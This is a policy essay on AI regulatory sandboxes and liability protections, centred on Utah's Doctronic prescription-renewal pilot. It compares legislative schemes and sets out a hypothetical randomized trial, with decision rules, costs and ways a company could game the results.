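### Sandboxes that leave lawsuits alone

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that hinder an AI product. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Applicants would have to show that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, as Tech Policy Press explains, and a company with a waiver could still be sued. Participants would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed consumers.

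Cruz says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity* that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass," because each company would sign an agreement to reduce risks to health and consumers. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing the bill, which would allow waivers of federal law for up to a decade. The law firm Steptoe notes that if an agency does not respond within 90 days, or 120 with an extension, the White House office would presume it has no objection. An understaffed agency could therefore lose its say over a dangerous product by missing a deadline.

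The main weakness is that a company must argue that benefits exceed risks before it has any results, and nobody has to test that claim afterward against a comparison group. The whole program would expire 12 years after the bill's passage unless Congress renewed it. PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, so it too will probably lapse in January.

A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026 created a sandbox where companies can test AI systems for 36 months without licenses or permits that the state would otherwise require. They report every quarter on how well their systems perform, what they are doing to reduce risks, and what consumers think. The state's technology department uses these reports to advise the legislature each year on future laws, according to the law firm Benesch.

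The protection in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* stops the attorney general and state agencies from punishing companies for breaking a waived rule. It does not mention suits by injured people. The state cannot waive the law's core prohibitions, which include designing AI to encourage self-harm. DLA Piper (2025) explains that officials can remove a company from the program if its system poses an undue risk or breaks a law they have not waived. But the program does not define undue risk by a measured rate of harm, so a company and the state could disagree about whether the same quarterly figures show one.

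The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or join one with other states. A company that follows its agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The regulator can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. At the end, the regulator writes a report on what the company did and learned, and the company can use this report to help show that its product meets the Act's requirements.

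European regulators also have to publish yearly reports on their sandboxes, including any incidents. The reports could reveal which rules are confusing or which safeguards fail. However, the sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies comply with existing law before putting a product on the market. A refill service could satisfy every requirement and still leave patients worse off than ordinary care would.

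### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's agreement comes closest to a design that produces evidence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that officials waived the state's requirements for prescribing and that the FDA signaled it did not plan to intervene. The software can renew about 190 drugs, including lisinopril and spironolactone, blood-pressure drugs that can raise potassium, so the case of the hypothetical patient with failing kidneys could occur in practice. Under Doctronic's proposal, the software asks about laboratory tests while taking the patient's history, but no step is described for retrieving the results.

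The agreement, available from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterward. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic has since told Fierce Healthcare that it will sample only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker check.

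Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests its software accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. It must also report complaints and any known harm from a renewal. But it does not have to search hospital records, so a patient who goes to the emergency room without telling Doctronic may never appear in its reports.

Injured patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Utah law also allows such agreements to provide for restitution to users, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains, but this one does not.

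The agreement lists many measures of success, such as physicians' agreement with the software and patients' satisfaction, but sets no numerical targets. Either side can end it at any time for any reason. This lets officials act quickly if they see a danger, but it also lets the company leave when the results start to look bad. Doctronic would then have to give the state a final report within 30 days, covering harm, complaints and lawsuits, but nobody would have to follow the patients after that.

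The term is also too short. It was to last 12 months from the last signature, on October 24, 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The service began in January 2026, more than two months into the term. Seven months later, the service was still in its first phase, and the state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

### What the Utah pilot has found

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would not agree with about 65 of those, and neither physician would support about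 22.

The software did not approve the other 280, and physicians would have considered it too cautious in about 87 of them. Doctronic says it can adjust the software to approve more. If it does, the results from the first five months will no longer describe the service patients are using.

The high agreement rate is encouraging, but the physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the software did not detect that a patient's kidneys were failing, the reviewer might also miss it and approve the renewal. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

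After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team found that people might be able to misuse the system deliberately, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

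The sample is far too small to rule out serious harm. By the rule of three, even if all 250 patients in the first phase were unharmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.2 percent, twice the 0.6 percent (60 admissions per 10,000) assumed for ordinary care in the earlier examples. And because a physician approved every renewal, the results can't show how the software will perform alone.

The state acknowledged that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits," though it had heard that patients liked that they could use the service at any hour and in several languages. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect core safety data first and data on health and costs later. Waiting is understandable for a small pilot, but researchers will find it harder to measure improvement if nobody recorded how patients were doing at the start.

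In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of it only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), but the state did not suspend the pilot. The two sides later formed a joint working group. By the time the State of Utah presented *Healthcare AI* to the board, officials had removed one drug from the list and tightened the rules on medical records.

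The American College of Physicians raised a more specific concern, that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. Counting how often physicians approve the software's decisions cannot show whether such illnesses are missed, because they may have nothing to do with the drug. Researchers would have to compare how soon doctors diagnose new problems in patients who use the service and in similar patients who do not.

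### What earlier sandboxes measured

Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 to let companies test new financial products on real customers. Its 2017 review found that about 90 percent of the firms that completed testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch, and at least 40 percent had received investment. The review described safeguards for customers but did not report how often customers lost money or how that compared with ordinary financial products.

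Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, led by Giulio Cornelli, later found that firms in the British sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital after entering, relative to firms that had not entered. This is good evidence that the sandbox helped start-ups, perhaps by reassuring investors. It does not show that customers were better off, because investors can also profit from a product that harms its users.

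Utah's sandbox for legal services, which the state's supreme court began in 2020, came closer to measuring harm. It let companies owned by nonlawyers offer legal help and required them to report complaints and the number of services they provided, so officials could calculate complaints of harm per service. But officials could not compare this rate with the rate for ordinary law firms, which do not report how many services they provide. Complaints also probably understate the harm, because customers may not realize that they got bad legal advice.

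### The part most often missing

The table compares the main schemes. The entry for SB 813 refers to its 2025 version.

| Scheme | Who gets protection, and from what | Required reports | Comparison arm | Who pays the injured | When protection ends | Results that end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (bill) | Developers, from suits over errors in tools that professionals use | Model card, specification and known failures | None | The professional, if liable | No end date | None |
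| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Developers of advanced models, from liability for catastrophes | Safety protocol and summary of tests | None | No provision | When overlapping federal rules arrive | None |
| Ball's proposal | Certified developers, from suits over customers' misuse | Whatever the certifier requires | None | The person who misused the model | No fixed date | None set in advance |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Certified developers, from injury and property claims | Certifiers' yearly reports on risks and safeguards | None | Other defendants, if liable | No fixed date; certifiers' terms last three years | Significant harm from a certified model can cost the certifier its status |
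| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Companies with waivers, from federal rules | Harm to consumers, within 72 hours | None | The company, if liable | After two to ten years | No set threshold |
| Texas sandbox | Participants, from state penalties | Quarterly performance, risks and feedback | None | The company, if liable | After 36 months | Undue risk, without a set threshold |
| Utah–Doctronic agreement | Doctronic and its named prescribers, from licensing enforcement | Monthly use, physician agreement, complaints and known harm | None | The company, if liable | After 12 months, with one extension | No set threshold |
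| EU sandboxes | Participants acting in good faith, from fines under the AI Act | Exit reports and yearly reports by regulators | None | The company, if liable | At the end of the agreed plan | A serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce |

None of the eight schemes requires a comparison arm, and almost none has a decision rule. Officials can usually stop a dangerous test, but no scheme specifies what rate of harm would be too high or how much benefit would justify continuing. None has a compensation fund, though this matters less in the sandboxes because injured people can still sue.

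One likely reason is that a legislature can easily demand reports, while a comparison arm requires money, researchers and people who agree to go without the product for a time. A comparison can also embarrass the company and the officials who approved the pilot. In Utah, it might show that the pilot's patients went to the hospital more often than other people. The pilot won't reveal this if it only counts agreement with physicians.

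Utah could do better. The state told the medical board about roughly 40 new proposals for pilots, and listed evidence from structured, monitored trials among the approaches it was considering. For services that start clinic by clinic, it could choose the order by lottery without taking away anyone's right to sue.

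## A worked scheme, from eligibility to verdict

Suppose a state legislature wants to know whether an AI service that renews prescriptions does more good than harm, but the company refuses to launch it while patients can sue. The scheme below is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative except those from published studies.

### The terms

In plain language, the law could set these terms:

1. The company may join once it has tested its software on old patient records and has insurance or a deposit large enough to pay likely claims. It may renew only listed drugs, for adults who already take them. For any drug that calls for blood tests, the software must have a recent result.
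2. A patient who signs a separate consent form cannot sue the company, or the developer of its underlying model, for carelessness or a defective product over a renewal made during the protected period. She can still sue over recklessness, fraud or concealment. People who did not sign keep all their claims, and the law protects nobody from claims over a catastrophe.
3. The company reports deaths and hospital admissions within three days of learning of them. Every month it reports near misses, months of treatment, software versions and the safeguards in force. It gives injured patients the same facts, and each night it copies its logs to an independent data center.
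4. Each of 240 clinics registers about 500 patients who want the service. The state then pairs similar clinics and holds a public lottery within each pair. The winner gets the service at once, and the other clinic continues with ordinary renewals until the final verdict.
5. Injured patients claim from a fund that the company pays for. A short table lists the injuries that the fund presumes the service caused, and patients can try to prove others.
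6. Protection begins on October 1, the day of the lottery, and covers only registered patients. Researchers publish the first 12 months of results by December 31 of the following year, just before the legislature's yearly session. Protection ends on June 30, 21 months after it began, with one possible extension of six months.

The rule on blood tests is a compromise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) rejected a strict requirement that the state's real pilot obtain each patient's health record, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But it proposed requiring a recent blood test for some riskier drugs, such as the diuretic chlorthalidone. Limiting the requirement to such drugs keeps most of the list open to people without a regular doctor.

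Patients need a separate consent form because few of them read terms of service. The model bill by Perault and Brennen would count a statement in those terms as clear disclosure, which is too weak for someone giving up a right to sue. The law should also void any cap on damages in the company's terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under such a cap, even a patient who could prove recklessness would recover almost nothing.

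### What ordinary care looks like

The service has to be judged against how doctors actually handle renewals. According to the Utah memorandum, covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little review of recent tests. *Care homes' use of medicines study* found monitoring errors in 32 of the 218 prescribed items that needed monitoring (15 percent), and about half of the errors involved diuretics. The hypothetical patient with failing kidneys might also have been harmed under ordinary care.

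Published error rates are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they vary so widely:

- Salema, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)*, put errors at about 5 percent of prescriptions in English general practice.
- *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system* reports errors in 48 percent of the prescriptions that pharmacists checked in the first month of a trial.
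- Danish pharmacies corrected only 23 in 10,000, according to *Medication errors in community pharmacies*.

Most of this spread probably comes from what researchers counted as an error and how hard they looked. If a company could define an error after the trial, it could pick a definition that produced the error rate it wanted.

The verdict should therefore depend mainly on hospital admissions. A panel of physicians who don't know which group each patient was in would count the admissions that a correct and timely prescription would probably have prevented. The count would include admissions caused by wrong renewals and by running out of medicine. Researchers would find the admissions in hospital records, because studies based on voluntary reports grossly underestimate errors, according to *Quality of medication use in primary care*.

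The scheme assumes that ordinary care leads to 60 hospital admissions for preventable drug harm per 10,000 patients a year. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* attributes about 7 percent of British hospital admissions to harm from drugs and says half of these are preventable. Assuming 10,000 patients on repeat medicines have 1,700 admissions of all kinds a year, about 60 would be for preventable drug harm. The same article cites a 2012 finding of one serious error in every 550 prescription items. *The scale of repeat prescribing* gives a figure of 13 items per patient a year, which implies about 236 serious errors per 10,000 patients, or roughly four for each preventable admission. The true American rate could be quite different, so the state should measure it before the lottery.

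### Putting harms and benefits on one scale

Suppose a service causes 10 extra admissions per 10,000 patients a year and saves each patient two hours. Whether it does more good than harm depends on the relative weight given to admissions and time saved.

One option is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. If patients lose an average of 0.5 QALYs per admission, because most recover but a few die, the service loses 5 QALYs. This measure leaves out the 20,000 hours saved, so the service looks harmful. QALYs also give less weight to extending the life of someone with a disability, and a 2010 federal law bars Medicare from using them as a threshold for coverage.

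Converting harms and benefits to dollars allows the hours saved to be counted alongside the injuries. At $50,000 per admission and $30 per hour, the service causes $500,000 in injuries and saves $600,000 in time, so it looks beneficial. At $20 per hour, it looks harmful again. A dollar total also hides that 10 people went to the hospital while 10,000 saved an average of two hours each. And if the cost of an injury includes lost wages, a retiree's injury counts for less than the same injury to a working lawyer.

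The legislature could instead list the outcomes separately, which avoids pricing an hour or a life, but somebody would still have to decide whether 20,000 hours are worth 10 admissions.

A list with limits fixed in advance is the best choice here because lawmakers must then make the trade-off openly, before they know whom it will favor. Researchers can publish QALY and dollar totals alongside the list, so that anyone who disagrees with the limits can see how much they matter.

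### The decision rule

The limit on harm is a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which a new treatment may be worse than the existing one and still be acceptable. Here it is 15 extra admissions per 10,000 patients a year. Researchers compare the margin with the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in admissions. If they used the measured difference alone, a tiny trial could pass by luck.

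Drug researchers normally choose a margin smaller than the benefit of the existing treatment. If patients who got no renewals would have 120 admissions per 10,000, ordinary care prevents 60 of them. A service within the margin would keep at least three-quarters of that benefit.

The service must also benefit patients, or lawmakers might approve one that was slightly more dangerous than ordinary care and no more useful. Requiring fewer admissions would be too demanding. *Medication Errors in Primary Healthcare* describes 30 randomized trials of attempts to improve primary care, which had limited or uncertain effects on admissions and deaths. The rule instead requires patients to spend at least five fewer days a year without medicine than under ordinary care, where the assumed figure is 30, again allowing for chance. Using that measure alone would be dangerous, because the patient with failing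 kidneys never went a day without the drug that harmed her.

With 60,000 patients in each group, the confidence interval extends about 11 admissions to either side of the measured difference. The service passes the safety test if the difference is below about 4. It fails if the difference is above about 11, because the whole interval then lies above zero. A difference between those values is inconclusive.

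These figures assume that patients at the same clinic are only slightly alike (a *ρ* of 0.001). If *ρ* were 0.01, the interval would be about twice as wide, and a service exactly as safe as ordinary care would pass less than a third of the time. The state should estimate *ρ* from old records and add clinics if necessary.

An independent safety board looks at the results twice before the end:

| Time of check | Extra admissions per 10,000 a year that trigger a review of every case | Extra admissions that end protection |
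|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Month 8 | 13 | 19 |

The limit is two standard errors for a review and three for stopping the service, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference at that point. A harmless service would have about a 4 percent chance of triggering a review and about a 1 in 400 chance of being stopped. The board can also act on a single death if the logs show a fault that could recur, such as an update that switched off the lab check.

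The scheme has no rule for stopping early when the service looks good, because an early lead is often partly luck and harms that develop slowly would not have appeared yet.

### Three possible results

| Result | Admissions under ordinary care | Admissions with the service | Difference and 95% interval | Days without medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear benefit | 60 | 45 | −15 (−25 to −5) | 30 falls to 18 |
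| Clear harm | 60 | 84 | +24 (+12 to +36) | 30 falls to 18 |
| Inconclusive | 60 | 66 | +6 (−5 to +17) | 30 falls to 20 |

#### Clear benefit

The state makes the company's permission to renew prescriptions permanent. The trial doesn't show whether the state should also keep the protection from lawsuits, because it compared a protected service with ordinary care and never tested an unprotected service.

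Insurance quotes can help answer it. Suppose the fund pays 24 claims a year averaging $50,000, which comes to $20 per patient. Legal costs in ordinary injury suits usually exceed what victims receive, so liability insurance would normally cost at least $40 per patient. The state shows the trial data to several insurers and asks for quotes. If the lowest quote is under $60 per patient, protection ends on June 30 as planned. If every quote is higher, insurers are charging for something beyond the measured injuries and normal legal costs, and the recommendation under the rule is a two-year extension. The state has to request the quotes itself, because the company would benefit from high ones.

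#### Clear harm

If the difference is 24 from the start, the board reviews every case in month 4 and, if it finds no fault to fix, protection ends in month 8. The company must help move patients to other care, and those already injured can still claim from the fund. Stopping in month 8 instead of month 21 prevents about 156 admissions.

#### An inconclusive result

Protection ends by default, including when the evidence is unclear. In that case, patients gave up lawsuits in return for an answer they did not get. If protection continued, the company would gain from slow recruitment and messy records. The service can stay open under ordinary liability if the state permits it.

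The case on the other side is serious because a service exactly as safe as ordinary care would, by chance alone, get an inconclusive result about one time in five. In the example, patients went 10 fewer days a year without medicine, and the best estimate of harm was well inside the margin. If the company closes because it fears lawsuits, patients without a doctor lose a service that was probably worth having. A good company might also refuse to join a trial with a 20 percent chance of an inconclusive result.

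The extension partly addresses this. Protection can continue for another six months if the company met its enrollment targets, delivered its data on time and had a best estimate inside the margin. Follow-up continues while lawmakers deliberate, so researchers would have 21 months of data by June 30. If the difference stayed at 6, the interval would shrink to about −3 to 15, right at the margin. A second inconclusive result ends the protection, because by then the company has had a fair chance, and a third attempt would require patients to keep giving up their claims for evidence that may never come.

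### Who gains and who loses

A good average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 5 percent of patients have failing kidneys:

| In every 10,000 patients | Admissions under ordinary care | Admissions with the service |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with failing kidneys | 10 | 20 |
| 9,500 others | 50 | 30 |
| All | 60 | 50 |

The service passes easily overall, although it doubles the risk of admission for patients with failing kidneys. The full trial would have 3,000 of these patients in each group, with about 60 admissions under ordinary care and 120 with the service. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

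Researchers would find harm to a particular group only if they looked for it, but checking dozens of groups would produce false alarms. The law therefore names four groups before the lottery: patients with failing kidneys, those over 75, those taking five or more medicines, and those without a regular doctor. Even with four groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent at the usual standard of evidence, so the law requires stronger evidence for each. If a group fares clearly worse, the company must stop serving that group but may keep serving everyone else.

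This will not protect very small groups. If a rare condition affected 1 patient in 500, each arm would have only 120 such patients, and a doubling from two or three admissions to five could easily be due to chance. The board would have to notice the pattern in near-miss reports and individual cases.

A total can also hide a transfer from patients to the company. Suppose the company dismisses the pharmacists who review risky renewals. For every 10,000 patients, it saves $300,000 ($30 each) and causes five more admissions, which cost patients $250,000. If lawmakers counted the company's profit as a benefit, society would appear to gain $50,000. Five admissions are also within the margin, so the service might still pass.

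The verdict therefore excludes the company's profit, and the company may not remove a safeguard during the trial without the board's approval. The company should also pay for the injuries, but it won't pay for all of them if the fund waits for claims. If only 40 percent of the losses lead to successful claims, the company pays $100,000 and still has a net gain of $200,000. The physicians' panel has already identified the relevant admissions, so the fund should contact those patients itself.

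### How a company could cheat

#### Enrolling easy cases

A company could make sign-up difficult for sicker patients, perhaps without meaning to. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) warns that requiring online access and photographs of old labels may exclude people who are less comfortable with technology. Because patients register before the lottery, both groups would be equally healthy and the comparison would still be fair. But it would provide no evidence about the sicker patients the company might serve later. The state should set a minimum number of patients for each of the four named groups, and the verdict should apply only to groups that reach their minimum.

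The company could also pass hard requests to physicians and report results only for the rest. In Utah's pilot, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, according to company data described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). To keep such handoffs from skewing the results, researchers count every registered patient at the service clinics, whoever handled the request.

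That solution can make a dangerous AI look safe if few patients use it. If the AI causes 20 extra admissions per 10,000 users but handles only a fifth of the patients, the measured difference is about 4 per 10,000, and the service could pass. The rule therefore treats a trial as inconclusive if the AI handled fewer than two-thirds of the patients.

#### Changing the model after good results

The company could run an expensive model during the trial and replace it with a cheap one afterward. A verdict on the service should therefore lapse automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings.

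Data escrow makes this enforceable. An independent data center holds the logs and a working copy of each version, so the company can't alter or withhold them. If an outside developer hosts the model, its contract must require it to keep old versions available for testing. Analysts run the old and new versions on the same 20,000 patient records. If the two versions differ on more than 1 percent of the decisions, the new version needs its own comparison. The analysts should also read the cases where the versions differ, since two dangerous differences matter more than 200 harmless ones.

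#### Leaving before the verdict

A company that expects to fail could quit in month 10, blame its finances and open in another state. Researchers could still finish the study, because they have the logs and collect hospital records themselves. The law also removes the company's protection retroactively, from the first day. By then, the fund would have paid $1 million to about 20 patients with successful claims, and they could sue for any losses it did not cover. Patients whose claims the fund had rejected could also sue, and everyone's deadline for suing would restart.

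This penalty is harsher than the one for concealing an injury, which ends protection only from the date the concealment began. A company that abandons the study or falsifies its data has broken the bargain that justified all its protection. It would have agreed to this penalty before joining. The penalty might not deter a company near bankruptcy, which is another reason to require a deposit.

The penalty needs an exception for safety. A company that stops because it has discovered a danger should keep its protection for past renewals, as long as it reports the danger promptly and cooperates with the study. Without that exception, the company would have a reason to keep a dangerous service running until the verdict.

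#### Dropping unfavorable outcomes

If a useless service is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. The company could then advertise that one and leave out the others.

Preregistration prevents this. Before the lottery, the state publishes every outcome to be measured, its definition, the margin and the method of analysis. During their pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic were free to change their data collection by mutual agreement, which could let them delay collecting data that might embarrass them. In this scheme, only the safety board can approve a change, and it must publish the reason before anyone sees the affected results.

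The company should not choose who analyzes the data. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. State officials also have a stake in a program they promoted, so the analysts should be able to publish their results without approval from the company or the state.

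### What it would cost

These are rough guesses for the full 21 months, plus later follow-up:

| Item | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting clinics and registering patients, at $10,000 per clinic | $2.4 million | State |
| Reviewing about 20,400 hospital admissions in the first year, at $100 each | $2.0 million | State |
| Independent analysis and data escrow | $1.5 million | State |
| Audits of the company | $0.8 million | Company |
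| Five years of later follow-up, paid in advance | $0.5 million | Company |
| Compensation for 42 injuries | $2.1 million | Company |
| Total | $9.3 million | State $5.9 million, company $3.4 million |

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price of a renewal in Utah's pilot as $4. At that price and 13 renewals per patient a year, the company would collect about $5.5 million in fees over 21 months. After paying its $3.4 million share, it would have about $2.1 million left to run the service. If it had to pay the whole cost, it would lose money before spending anything on software or staff, so only a company with wealthy investors could join.

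The company should always pay for the injuries it causes and for checks on its honesty. Taxpayers have a better reason to pay for the comparison, because rival companies, other states and future patients can use the results. State funding also makes the analysts less dependent on the company. If the service passes, the state could recover part of its money through a fee on the company's renewals.

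Some of the scheme's burden on patients will not appear in any budget. Injured patients may go uncompensated if nobody connects their illness to the service. If the service is as good as in the clear-benefit example, about 110 patients in the comparison group who would have stayed well with it will go to the hospital during the first 15 months. However, the company would not have launched the service without the scheme, so those patients would not have had it anyway.

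Whether the trial is worth $9.3 million depends on how many people might eventually use the service. If the service spread untested to 2 million patients and caused 15 extra hospital admissions per 10,000 patients each year, those 3,000 admissions would cost $150 million a year. The trial would pay for itself if it had at least a 1 in 16 chance of preventing a single year of that harm. For a service that will never have more than 20,000 users, the same rate of harm would cost at most $1.5 million a year, and a trial on this scale would not be worthwhile. The state would do better to leave that service's company liable and require it to report patient injuries.
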